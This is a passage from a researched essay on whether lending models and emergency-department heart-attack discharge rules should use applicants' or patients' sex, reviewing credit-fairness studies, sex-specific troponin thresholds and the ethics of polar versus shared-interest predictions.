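| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | About +1 | About 0 |

If a simulated credit model could use both race and gender, about 15 more of every 1,000 women who apply would get a loan. Women's average interest rate would barely change, perhaps because the newly approved women would be riskier than those the lender already accepts. About 30 fewer of every 1,000 Black applicants would get a loan, because the model without them underestimates these applicants' risk. The simulation does not isolate the effect of gender because it adds race and gender together.

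Removing gender would hardly change the model's overall accuracy. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model without gender ranks the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the model with gender. A lender that monitored only this figure would not notice the error in women's scores.

Coots and colleagues acknowledge that comparing profits can reveal unfair prices but not unfair refusals, because a lender earns nothing on a loan it does not make. They also note that their audit covers a single lender, and that the gaps may differ in size and direction for other loans and borrowers. The researchers had to rely on a reconstruction of the lender's model and on guesses about gender. They cite work on race suggesting that such guesses make gaps look smaller than they are, so the true gap between women and men may be larger.

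Even so, this is the strongest evidence that a gender-blind model disadvantages women in practice, because it follows real loans to repayment and tests the obvious alternatives. The researchers also cite a study of subprime borrowers in which credit scores overestimated women's risk.

US law does not allow the correction. Coots and colleagues argue that the unequal prices could be unlawful as disparate impact, but Regulation B no longer recognises such claims.

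### Simulations of different laws

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) compared how different laws affect the same borrowers. They trained models on public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, under three legal regimes. In the first, like Singapore's, lenders may collect and use gender. In the second, like the EU's, they may collect it but not use it. In the third, like the one for most US consumer loans, they may do neither.

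Withholding gender increased discrimination nearly 2.8-fold and reduced profit by about 0.25%, Ovchinnikov writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. The researchers measured discrimination by positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may have held women to a stricter standard. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that the data covered more than 300,000 borrowers and that, in one simulation, allowing lenders to use gender cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged.

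The 2.8-fold increase is a ratio, so it does not show how large the original gap was. The measure can also suggest discrimination where there is none. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact risk of default and approves anyone below 10%. Half of the approved women have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, while all the approved men have an 8% risk. Then 95% of the approved women and 92% of the approved men repay, although the lender applied one standard to everyone. Coots and colleagues compared profits instead of default rates to reduce this problem.

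In traditional statistical models such as logistic regression, the harm came from the missing variable itself, as in the invented example. In machine-learning models, it came from changes in how training built and selected the other variables without gender. The machine-learning models were still less discriminatory and more profitable than the traditional ones.

Kelley and colleagues also tested remedies for lenders that may not use gender in decisions:

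- **Rebalancing the training data.** The lender adds copies of women's records or drops some of the men's. In the invented example, training on three women for every two men would lower the estimate to 9.6%. The lender would then approve the 250 women, but also 750 men whose real risk is 12%.
- **Using gender to choose the model's settings.** The lender consults gender when it decides, for example, how many variables the model should have, but not when it fits the model or scores applicants.
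- **Predicting gender.** The lender trains a second model to guess each applicant's gender from other data and uses the guess in the decision.

All of these methods reduced discrimination, and predicting gender worked especially well. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% while raising profit by 0.15%. However, a US lender could hardly adopt this method, because the prediction would be a deliberate substitute for gender, which the lender is not allowed to consider.

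Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, used gender more thoroughly by training separate models for women and men, so that the same fact could count differently for each. This might matter because, in the European car loans, being single raised a man's predicted risk about twice as much as a woman's, measured in log-odds.

The data came from RappiCard Mexico, which issues credit cards to users of a delivery app, and covered applicants without a conventional credit score. The separate models would approve 12.3% of the women whom a joint model rejects, and reject 4.0% of the women whom it approves. The women who would gain access to credit outnumber those who would lose it by 2.6 to 1. Men's access would barely change, and the default rate would stay at about 10%.

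### The Apple Card complaint

In November 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not consider gender. Commentators saw the omission of gender as a sign of the problem. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* suggested that the model had probably learned from a history in which women received less credit.

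New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, investigated and reached a different conclusion in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. They found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. In the couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other just one. The regulator did criticise the bank's customer service and its failure to explain its decisions.

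This finding does not show whether the model overestimated women's risk. In the invented example, all applicants have the same file and get the same answer, so a comparison of women and men with equivalent files would find nothing wrong. Coots and colleagues make this point about audits of blind models in general.

To detect the error, an auditor has to compare predicted defaults with actual ones, which takes time. The regulator analysed applications from the card's first three months, so the case is poor evidence on whether gender-blind models harm women.

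### Does removing gender remove its influence?

Proxies preserve part of gender's influence in a blind model, which can help women. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the invented example have identical files except for their occupations, and occupation itself has no effect on repayment. 300 applicants (180 women and 120 men) work in jobs where women are common, and the other 700 (70 women and 630 men) work in jobs where women are rare. A blind model would still estimate a risk of 9.6% for the first group and 11.6% for the second. The lender would approve 180 of the 250 women, along with 120 men whose real risk is 12%, and refuse the other 70 women.

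When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed gender from the model of European car loans, it similarly gave more weight to occupation. A typically female occupation predicted a lower risk of default, and its coefficient went from −0.51 to −0.61. Removing the variables most closely associated with gender made the model significantly less accurate.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends looking for this kind of shift. If a variable's estimated effect changes when the analyst accounts for the protected attribute, the variable is probably serving as a proxy. Another test is whether the permitted variables can predict the attribute. According to the paper, this is weaker evidence because it shows that a model could use the variables as proxies, but not how much a particular model does so.

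Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, applied the prediction test to 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Given a randomly chosen woman and man, their best model correctly identified which was which about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Age and marital status were strong predictors of gender, and credit limits and recent bills also helped predict it.

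They conclude that a gender-blind model still discriminates through these proxies. Their evidence supports a weaker claim. A score of 65% means that most of the information about gender was missing, and their credit models passed the usual fairness tests. Home Credit's much richer data allowed better guesses, but the 91% accuracy figure is not directly comparable because accuracy depends partly on the mix of borrowers. Where 80% of borrowers are men, always guessing "man" would be right 80% of the time.

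Other researchers have found that leaving gender out of a credit model often works as intended. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) tested a range of models on a database of retail borrowers. The models that used gender failed the fairness tests. Most of those without it passed, whichever metric the researchers used, though some highly non-linear models still failed.

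These results seem to contradict those of Kelley and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Some of Hurlin and colleagues' tests require equal approval rates for women and men, either overall or among people with similar files. The aware model in the invented example would fail both kinds of test, because the lender approves the women and refuses men with the same file.

Lenders that find a proxy can also delete it and lose accuracy, or keep it and accept some legal risk. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the lender identifies significant proxies and adjusts their values so that they reveal less about the protected attribute. The paper includes a disclaimer that it does not describe the practices of the lending platform Upstart.

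Weakening proxies for gender may not help women. In the invented example, 180 women get loans only because their occupation reveals something about their gender, and they could lose those loans if the lender weakens that proxy. Other proxies do harm women. If earlier lenders gave women low credit limits without good reason, and a model treats a low limit as a sign of risk, the model continues that discrimination. Testing how well a variable predicts gender cannot distinguish between these cases, so the lender also needs to know whether the variable makes its estimates for women more or less accurate.

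### The case for lifting the ban

Kelley and colleagues want lawmakers to reconsider the bans on collecting and using protected attributes. Sean Higgins, one of the researchers on the Mexican study, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that lenders should use gender in their models.

Their case depends on women being the better risk. Kelley says in Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley* that women would benefit in the setting she studied because they are more creditworthy than men but are in the minority. If the default rates in the invented example were reversed, to 12% for women and 8% for men, the average would be 9%. A lender with a blind model would then approve everyone, while a lender with an aware model would refuse the women. Andreeva and Matuszyk caution that women may not be the better risk in every context or for every type of credit.

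The simulated fall in approvals for Black applicants shows that this reversal is a practical concern. Letting lenders use whatever improves accuracy would help women in some markets, hurt them in others, and probably make credit harder to get for many Black Americans. Lawmakers could lift the ban for gender alone, or let lenders use gender only in women's favour, much as US scoring systems may use age but not against elderly applicants. Supporters of either rule would need a reason beyond accuracy for favouring women.

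Allowing lenders to use gender could also help those who want to discriminate. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, told MIT Technology Review that bad actors could start "discriminating wildly in a way that's very hard to police". A regulator can enforce a complete ban fairly easily by switching the gender in applicants' data and checking whether the decisions change. If the law allowed lenders to use gender accurately, a regulator would have to work out how much weight the repayment data justified giving it. Lenders would choose the data and the method, and could hide an excessive penalty for women in a complicated model.

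Lenders do not always follow the evidence on repayment, even when doing so would be profitable. Chioda and colleagues cite research from Chile in which women's loan requests were 18% less likely to succeed than equivalent requests from men, although women repaid at higher rates. In Turkey, loan officers were 26% more likely to demand a guarantor when an identical application came from a woman. These findings make it unwise to assume that lenders would use a gender-aware model in good faith, although they do not show how lenders would use one. The simulations cannot refute Selbst's objection because they all assume a lender that uses gender only to predict repayment.

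Regulators could reduce the danger by setting the adjustment themselves. Since 2021, Mexican banks have had to assume a lower probability of default for women when they calculate their reserves against losses. For personal loans the reduction is 4%, so an estimate of 10% becomes 9.6%. The rule doesn't cover loan approvals, but a similar one for credit scores would leave lenders less room for abuse. Without such a safeguard, letting lenders use gender would risk abuse for a modest gain of 15 more approvals per 1,000 women.

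Selbst also worries about people who are non-binary or transgender. A model with two gender categories has no estimate for a non-binary applicant, and a lender would probably have too few such borrowers to calculate one. A transgender woman whose records still list her as male would get the men's estimate of 12% in the invented example, and correcting the record would lower it to 8% even though her finances had not changed. Guessing gender from names would add mistakes. With a blind model, these applicants don't have to fit a category, though its proxies may still produce wrong estimates for them.

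Kelley and colleagues say that firms should at least be able to collect gender to measure discrimination. This would avoid most objections to using it in decisions and let a lender find out whether its model overestimates women's risk. Correcting the error would still be difficult. Coots and colleagues suggest looking for other financial variables that explain why women repay more often, but they do not know what those variables are or whether lenders could collect them.

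## Does knowing a patient's sex improve the decision to discharge?

A credit model without gender tends to overestimate women's risk, but in a hospital the main worry is that a rule that ignores sex might underestimate it and lead doctors to send some women home with a heart attack. In chest pain, which is well studied, doctors who use separate thresholds for women and men find heart damage in many more women, but researchers have not yet shown that those women do better as a result. Studies disagree on whether the threshold for sending someone home should be lower or higher for women than for men.

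### From blood test to discharge

Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain are not having a heart attack. Doctors check for one by asking about symptoms, recording the heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG) and measuring blood levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Troponin levels start to rise within two or three hours of the damage, peak after 12 to 24 hours and can stay high for weeks.

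If the ECG shows a blocked artery, the patient needs treatment at once. For everyone else, hospitals rely on two troponin thresholds. Doctors use the higher one to diagnose heart injury. Laboratories set it at the 99th percentile of healthy people, which only one in a hundred exceeds. Patients have an acute heart injury if at least one result is above this level and their troponin rises or falls between samples. If they also have symptoms or other signs that the heart is short of blood, doctors diagnose a heart attack.

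The lower threshold is used to rule out a heart attack. A patient whose first result falls below it can often go home after one blood test, as long as the symptoms began more than three hours earlier and the ECG is reassuring. A patient whose result lies between the two thresholds usually waits an hour or two for a second sample.

A hospital cannot safely send patients home just because a single sample is below the diagnostic threshold. Mills, Newby and colleagues report in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026) that this would miss about one heart attack in ten, and up to three in ten among patients who arrive within three hours of their first symptoms. The document, which four international heart societies published in August, sets the standard for diagnosing heart attacks. It also sets different ECG criteria for women and men. In two of the chest leads, a rise in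 one part of the trace counts as a warning sign at 1.5 mm in women, 2 mm in men aged 40 or over, and 2.5 mm in younger men.

### Why the same result can mean different things

Healthy men have more troponin in their blood than healthy women. In *Sex-specific high-sensitivity troponin T cut-points have similar safety but lower efficacy*, Montgomery, Ashburn and colleagues (2025) attribute this to differences in heart mass, body composition and the rate at which heart cells die.

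On a widely used troponin test made by Abbott, the 99th percentile among healthy people is 34 nanograms per litre (ng/L) for men and 16 for women. For both sexes together it is 26, which the manufacturer calculated from 4,590 samples, according to *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015). A hospital that uses 26 as its only threshold would call a woman's result of 20 normal, although fewer than one healthy woman in a hundred has a level that high.

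The single threshold for this test comes from data on men and women together, and it suits neither. Favaro (2026), in *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms*, says the usual threshold was based on data from men, which is not quite right for this test. A single threshold can also produce false alarms in men. The review *Gender Specificities of Cardiac Troponin Serum Levels* cites a study in which more than 10% of men aged 65 to 74 without cardiovascular disease exceeded the single threshold for another version of the test.

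An invented example shows how this could affect discharge. Suppose that, at one troponin value, the risk of a heart attack or death within 30 days is 1.4% for women and 0.6% for men, and that 46% of the patients are women. A hospital that ignores sex sees only the average:

0.46 × 1.4% + 0.54 × 0.6% = 0.97%

If the hospital ignores sex and discharges patients whose risk is below 1%, it sends everyone home. Among 10,000 such patients, 64 of the 4,600 women and 32 of the 5,400 men would have a heart attack or die within a month. If the hospital used sex, it would discharge the men and keep the women for more tests. It would have a chance to help the 64 women, but it would also keep more than 4,500 women who would have been fine at home.

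As in lending, the result depends on the mix of men and women. If more than half of the patients were women, the hospital that ignored sex would keep every patient.

Knowing a patient's sex clearly helps in this example. But the example assumes that women have a higher risk than men at the same troponin value and that the women who stay in hospital benefit from it, and either assumption could be wrong.

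### Do women benefit from their own diagnostic threshold?

Shah and colleagues studied 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks at an Edinburgh hospital in 2012. The doctors treating them saw only the results of an older, less sensitive test. Two cardiologists later reviewed the records and diagnosed each patient three times, using a different test or threshold each time. The table counts the common type of heart attack, which usually starts with a clot in a diseased coronary artery.

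| Test and threshold | Women diagnosed (of 504) | Men diagnosed (of 622) |
|---|---|---|
| Older test, 50 ng/L for everyone | 55 (11%) | 117 (19%) |
| Newer test, 26 ng/L for everyone | 80 (16%) | 142 (23%) |
| Newer test, 16 ng/L for women and 34 for men | 111 (22%) | 131 (21%) |

The number of women diagnosed doubled. A little over half of the increase came from the lower threshold for women, and the rest from the better test.

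A higher count does not prove that the new diagnoses are right. Troponin is part of the definition of a heart attack, so a lower threshold necessarily produces more heart attacks, and Mills and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists independently of troponin. The women's later outcomes are better evidence. Those whom the older test had missed were evidently ill, since 25% of them died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 24% of those whom it had caught and 4% of women without a heart attack.

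Researchers then gave doctors the new results to see whether patients did better. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) analysed High-STEACS, a trial of 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. Each hospital started with the older test and one threshold for everyone, then switched at a randomly assigned time to the newer test, with thresholds of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. Laboratories ran both tests throughout but told doctors only one result, so the researchers could find comparable patients before and after the switch.

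The new test and thresholds increased the number of women with detected heart injury by 42%, from 3,521 to 4,991, and the number of men by 6%. About one in five patients of each sex now had a detected injury.

Women's health did not clearly improve after the switch. Before it, 18% of women with heart injury had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% afterward. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated a slightly higher risk in the later group (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33), but the range is compatible with a small benefit or a moderate harm. Among men, the rate fell from 18% to 15%, although that change could also be chance.

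Lee and colleagues offer several explanations, of which the most important may be that doctors did not act on the new information as much as they could have. As the cardiologist Sharonne Hayes says in TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, "if you don't use the results to improve care, you haven't gained anything." After the switch, 15% of women with heart injury had a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 34% of men. Women were also less likely than men to receive statins (16% vs. 26%) or a pair of drugs that prevent clots (26% vs. 43%).

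Treatment may also help these women less than it helps men. Men who had an artery reopened or bypassed had about half the odds of a later heart attack or cardiovascular death as men who did not, after adjustment, while for women the odds were only about 10% lower. But doctors chose whom to treat, so these figures may partly reflect their choices. More women than men also had heart injury from causes other than poor blood flow to the heart, and no trial has established a treatment for that kind of injury.

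High-STEACS cannot show what the separate thresholds achieved on their own, because hospitals changed the test at the same time. CODE-MI, a Canadian trial, should be able to. Its 30 hospitals already use one threshold for everyone and will introduce a lower one for women at randomly assigned times, according to the design paper, *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin—Optimizing the Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction/Injury in Women*. The researchers plan to include about 24,000 patients and follow them for two years, counting deaths, heart attacks, admissions for heart failure and urgent procedures on the arteries. The sponsor's registry entry, *Hs-cTn* (BC Centre for Improved Cardiovascular Health), lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting, and gives no results. *DANSPOT*, a similar trial in 22 of Denmark's 23 clinical centres, is testing thresholds specific to the Danish population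 and to each sex.

*High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I and Clinical Outcomes* (2026) is more encouraging because it linked a sensitive test with separate thresholds for men and women to better long-term outcomes. But it also found that moderately obese patients had a 68% lower hazard than patients of normal weight. An effect that large suggests that the patients differed in ways the analysis did not capture, so High-STEACS remains the better evidence.

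In 2018, without waiting for CODE-MI, the heart societies recommended separate thresholds for men and women with the most sensitive tests. Their new standard makes these thresholds part of the definition of heart injury. Mills, who chaired the task force for the European society, also worked on both Scottish studies. The task force's main reason is that a single threshold under-recognises injury in women. This is a sound reason to define injury separately for each sex, since "abnormal" then means a level that one in a hundred healthy people of that sex exceeds, but it is a weaker reason to expect women to live longer. In its *Recommendations for further research*, NICE, England's health guidance body, still calls for research on how separate thresholds affect treatment and outcomes.

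Even with separate thresholds, a positive troponin result is also less likely to mean the common type of heart attack in a woman than in a man. *Cardiac Troponin Thresholds and Kinetics to Differentiate Myocardial Injury and Myocardial Infarction* found that 39% of women above 16 ng/L on arrival had this type, compared with 56% of men above 34 ng/L. A doctor who treated the two results as equivalent would overestimate the woman's chance of having it.

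### Do women need a different threshold for going home?

Mills and colleagues keep the rule-out threshold the same for both sexes. They reason that it sorts patients by risk and does not define a disease. Two large studies have tested whether using the same threshold is safe, and their results conflict.

The American College of Cardiology's *Uniform or Sex-Specific Troponin Thresholds to Rule Out MI* (2024) summarises a reassuring study of 16,792 patients at hospitals that used a troponin threshold of 5 ng/L for everyone. The rule classified 73% of women and 62% of men as low risk. Doctors sent home 81% of low-risk patients of each sex, and fewer than five patients, or under 0.1%, had a heart attack or died of a heart condition within 30 days.

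The researchers then calculated separate thresholds of 6 ng/L for women and 4 ng/L for men. The women's threshold was higher, the reverse of the pattern in diagnosis. Using these thresholds would have put about 4 percentage points more women and 7 points fewer men in the low-risk group. The College saw little use in the change.

The second study reached the opposite conclusion. Its lead author, the Norwegian cardiologist Ingar Ziad Restan, described it in Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *Exploring sex-specific high-sensitivity cardiac troponin thresholds* (2026). Restan's team analysed nearly 2,000 patients in Norway and a group of similar size in Edinburgh, using three manufacturers' tests. In the Norwegian group, the standard thresholds caught fewer than 99% of women's heart attacks on each test, but they generally met the safety criteria in men. For the Siemens test, the team proposed replacing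 the single threshold of 3 ng/L with 2 ng/L for women and 7 ng/L for men. Fewer women could then go home after one sample, while the share of men who could would rise from 17% to 54%.

| Purpose and test | Single threshold (ng/L) | Women (ng/L) | Men (ng/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing injury, Abbott troponin I | 26 | 16 | 34 |
| Diagnosing injury, Roche troponin T | 19 | 14 | 22 |
| Ruling out, Abbott troponin I (2024 study) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
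| Ruling out, Siemens troponin I (2026 study) | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Manufacturers do not standardise their tests, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

Much of the disagreement is probably because the researchers defined safety differently. The 2024 study aimed for a high negative predictive value, the share of people below the threshold who are not having a heart attack. Restan's team aimed for high sensitivity, the share of heart attacks that produce a result above the threshold. When men have more heart attacks, a threshold can be safer for women by one measure and safer for men by the other.

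Suppose that 50 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men with chest pain are having heart attacks. The threshold clears 700 of the women and 550 of the men, including one person of each sex who is having a heart attack. Sensitivity is 98% for women (49 of 50) and 99% for men (99 of 100), so the threshold misses a larger share of women's heart attacks. But a cleared woman has a 1 in 700 chance of having a heart attack, compared with 1 in 550 for a cleared man. Someone who wants equal sensitivity would lower the women's threshold, while someone who wants equal predictive value would raise it.

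The predictive value is more relevant when a doctor is deciding whether one patient can go home, because the doctor already knows that the result is low. Sensitivity matters more to women as a group, because it shows what share of women having heart attacks the hospital sends home. Restan does not conclude that current practice is unsafe. Doctors also consider symptoms and the ECG, and Restan calls for larger studies before any hospital changes its thresholds.

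Montgomery and colleagues used the diagnostic thresholds to decide who could go home. They analysed 1,430 patients at eight US sites in STOP-CP, a study funded by Roche, which makes the test. A patient could go home if two samples taken about an hour apart were both at or below the threshold. A single threshold cleared 72.5% of patients, and separate thresholds for men and women cleared 70.6%. With either approach, 24 of the cleared patients, a little over 2%, had a heart attack or died of a heart condition within 30 days.

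The separate thresholds detected heart attacks in three women whom the single threshold had missed, but missed three men whom it had caught. They also kept 27 more patients in hospital unnecessarily. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that separate thresholds make discharge less efficient and no safer.

The study's case details are more favorable to the separate thresholds. Two of the three women had a coronary artery problem that doctors could treat with a procedure. All three men had heart attacks in which another condition left the heart short of oxygen. Detecting the two women's heart attacks may well be more valuable than detecting the three men's, but six patients are far too few to settle this. The study also left out the change between the two samples, which real discharge rules include and which may reveal a heart attack in either sex.

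Montgomery and colleagues argue more convincingly that adjusting for sex alone is too simple. According to Mills and colleagues, age matters as much as sex, since one in three patients over 75 with a possible heart attack has a raised troponin, compared with one in 20 under 50. Losing half of one's kidney function also roughly doubles the normal troponin level. A prediction model can allow for all these factors, which a threshold can hardly do. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* reports that even separate thresholds for women and men predicted heart attacks less well in women, older people, and people with heart disease or poor kidney function.

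### Who goes home, and who comes back?

In the United States, women who go to an emergency department with chest pain seem to come to less harm afterwards than men. If hospitals were sending too many women home, we would expect the reverse. ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) reports on 40,979 adults who came to 25 emergency departments with chest pain in 2021. Within 30 days, 2.4% of the women and 5.2% of the men had a heart attack or died. Women's odds were still 35% lower after the researchers adjusted for cardiovascular risk and the first troponin result.

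In the invented example, women with a given troponin value had more than twice the risk of men, but in these hospitals women seem to have had the lower risk at similar values. A discharge model that used sex might therefore send more women home.

Women were also less likely to be hospitalised within 30 days. About 30% of women and 36% of men were, and the adjusted odds were 7% lower for women. These figures probably include people who were admitted on their first visit, so they do not measure readmission. Women were not discharged too readily given their risk, since their odds of hospitalisation were only slightly lower than men's, while their odds of a heart attack or death were much lower.

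Women were less likely than men to have a stress test, a scan of the coronary arteries or an angiogram (an X-ray of those arteries), at 15% versus 20%. Doctors who look less often for heart disease will find less of it, so some of women's advantage may reflect unrecorded heart attacks. Deaths are much harder to miss, but the report combines them with heart attacks.

In the Edinburgh study, among patients without a heart attack on either test, 4% of women and 8% of men died or returned with a heart attack within a year, even though the women were older on average. In High-STEACS, rates of later heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths among patients without heart injury were similar, at 2% for women and 3% for men. Neither study suggests that women who leave hospital with low troponin are at greater risk than men who do.

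Before the High-STEACS hospitals changed their test and thresholds, a quarter of the women with heart injury stayed 8 hours or less, and many of them went home the same day. After the change, the shortest quarter of stays lasted up to 28 hours. For men, the figure rose from 14 hours to 31. Doctors evidently kept many of these patients longer because of the new results, but the trial did not find that this helped the women.

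### What would a model learn from past discharges?

A hospital that wants a discharge model has to choose what it should predict. The simplest choice is the doctors' decision, since the records show who went home. But a model that predicts decisions copies whatever mistakes the doctors made, including any tendency to take women's symptoms less seriously.

There is some evidence of such a tendency. In the Edinburgh study, 80% of women diagnosed with a heart attack by the older test saw a cardiologist, compared with 95% of men. Doctors prescribed statins on discharge to 60% of the women and 85% of the men. The women were older, but Shah and colleagues found similar differences when they divided the patients by age.

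High-STEACS showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Even among patients with the common type of heart attack, 53% of women and 73% of men had an angiogram after hospitals introduced the new test. Women under 73 received less treatment than men of the same age. Lee and colleagues mention bias among doctors and biological differences in how women develop heart disease as possible causes. Their data cannot separate the two, because doctors may have had good reasons that the records do not contain.

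Favaro reports the case of Karen Humphrey, a 47-year-old Canadian who went to hospital with squeezing in her chest and pain down one arm. Doctors told her that her troponin was too low for a heart attack and considered her low risk because of her age. She insisted on more tests, and an angiogram revealed a 90% blockage in an artery. When the pain returned after treatment, the hospital repeatedly sent her home because her troponin was not very high. After she refused to leave, she had another heart attack while staff were monitoring her. One case cannot show how common such discharges are, or whether a lower threshold would have changed her care. But a dataset of past discharges would list her each time as a woman with chest pain who was well enough to go home.

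A model can learn the same habits from doctors' descriptions of symptoms. Chest pain is the most common symptom of a heart attack in both sexes, but women more often have others as well, such as nausea or pain between the shoulder blades. Mills and colleagues discourage the word "atypical" for such symptoms because doctors apply it more often to women and it may delay the diagnosis. A model that uses doctors' notes could learn to treat the word as a sign of low risk, whether or not it also receives the patient's sex.

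Predicting what happens to patients is better than predicting what doctors do, but it does not remove the problem. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the same test results go home, and that 50 in each group have a heart attack within a month. Doctors investigate women less thoroughly, so they record 30 of the women's heart attacks and 40 of the men's. A model that uses sex would estimate the risk at 3% for women and 4% for men. If the cut-off for discharge were between those figures, the hospital would send the women home and keep the men, although the true risk is 5% for both.

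A blind model would do less harm here because it would estimate 3.5% for everyone, though that estimate would still be too optimistic for both women and men. In the earlier example, with risks of 1.4% and 0.6%, the blind model put women in danger. Which model is better for women therefore depends on whether the difference in the data comes from their bodies or from their care. The hospital cannot determine this by testing accuracy on its own records, because the aware model would look more accurate in both cases.

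To find out, a hospital needs outcomes that do not depend on how hard its doctors looked for disease. One such outcome is death, which national registers record. High-STEACS used such registers to follow every patient. But few patients die within a month of going home, so a single hospital would have to wait a long time for enough deaths to train a model. The hospital could also give a random sample of low-risk women and men the same follow-up tests, whether or not their doctors thought the tests necessary. If the tests found more heart disease in the women than the records suggested, the hospital would know that its data understated their risk, and roughly by how much.

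## What difference between a loan and a discharge could justify different rules?

Knowing a person's sex can improve predictions about both loan repayment and heart attacks, so accuracy alone cannot explain why doctors may use it and lenders may not. The best explanation starts with people's interests, because patients usually gain from an accurate prediction, whereas loan applicants gain from a favourable one. That makes fairness between women and men a harder problem in lending, but the case for banning lenders from considering sex also depends on how they have treated women and on how little accuracy they lose by ignoring it.

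In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2025) notes that courts sometimes defend bans on using sex in lending decisions by calling it irrelevant to whether someone will repay a loan. Hellman rejects this defence because sex does help to predict repayment. She still thinks the law is right to forbid lenders to use sex, so she needs a reason other than accuracy.

Perhaps the difference is how much gender helps with each prediction. On Abbott's troponin test, the diagnostic threshold for men is more than twice the one for women, while gender added almost nothing to the overall accuracy of the US online lender's reconstructed model. But Regulation B makes no exception for a lender that finds sex to be a strong predictor, and a good reason for this is that a strong correlation can itself result from injustice.

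Hellman (2020), in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, illustrates this with *Reed v. Reed* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that preferred men to women as administrators of a dead relative's estate. Men probably had more financial training on average at the time. If schools had shut out even more women, sex would have predicted financial skill better, but the preference would have been no fairer. Hellman credits the point to the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon.

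### Conflicting interests

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that concerns about fairness depend on whether the people involved want the same thing from a prediction. They call a prediction polar if a higher estimate, or a lower one, is always better for the person being assessed. A loan applicant wants a low estimate of risk whether or not it is accurate, while the lender wants an accurate one. In a non-polar decision, such as whether to take a statin, the patient and the doctor both want to weigh the benefits correctly against the harms.

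Paulus and Kent borrow from political philosophy the idea that questions of justice arise when people's claims conflict. Where interests coincide, they think a hospital only has to make sure its model is unbiased. If an attribute is an important predictor of health, omitting it leads to worse decisions for every group. Their main example is race, but they say the discussion may also apply to sex.

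Neither sex has a reason to object when the hospital in the invented example starts to use sex in its discharge decisions. Women in the example have the higher risk at one troponin value, so the hospital keeps them for more tests and still sends the men home. The women gain, provided the tests help them, and the men lose nothing. If most of the patients were women, the hospital would have been keeping everyone until then, and the men would gain by going home.

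In the invented lending example, considering applicants' sex can give men a complaint that nobody in the hospital example has. Men are the riskier group, with 12% defaulting. If 750 of the 1,000 applicants are women, a lender that starts to consider sex refuses 250 men it would otherwise have approved, although 220 of them would have repaid. With fewer women, the lender might refuse the men anyway. But if it sets interest rates by risk, considering sex always raises the men's rates.

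This difference is real, but it does not show that lenders should ignore sex. Using income is just as polar, since a lender that starts checking it makes low earners worse off, yet hardly anyone wants to forbid that. Paulus and Kent accept the use of income, assets and credit history even when these correlate with race. They hold that using race itself would be unethical, even if it made the model much better and produced a net economic benefit, because it would be disparate treatment. That reason assumes that race should be a protected attribute, so it does not explain why sex should be one and income should not.

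The argument also gives no reason to prefer the men's complaint to the women's. If only 250 of the 1,000 applicants are women, a lender that ignores sex refuses 230 women who would have repaid.

Discharge is sometimes polar. Suppose an extra night in hospital is worthwhile for a patient whose risk is above 1%, but other people are waiting for beds, so the hospital keeps only those above 2%. A patient with a risk of 1.5% would be better off staying, but the hospital sends her home. She would gain from a score that overstated her risk, just as a borrower gains from one that understates it. Paulus and Kent accept that medical decisions become polar when hospitals ration care, and that the polarity of a prediction may not be obvious. Loan applicants also have some interest in accuracy, because a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than one whom the lender refused. Lending is usually much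 more polar than discharge, but the difference can be smaller when a hospital is full.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that fairness matters only in polar decisions, where the decision-maker's interests conflict with those of the person affected. In Grote and Keeling's view, patients have a fairness complaint if bias makes diagnoses less accurate for their group or makes missed disease more common among them. This could happen to women with chest pain even though they and their doctors both want the right diagnosis.

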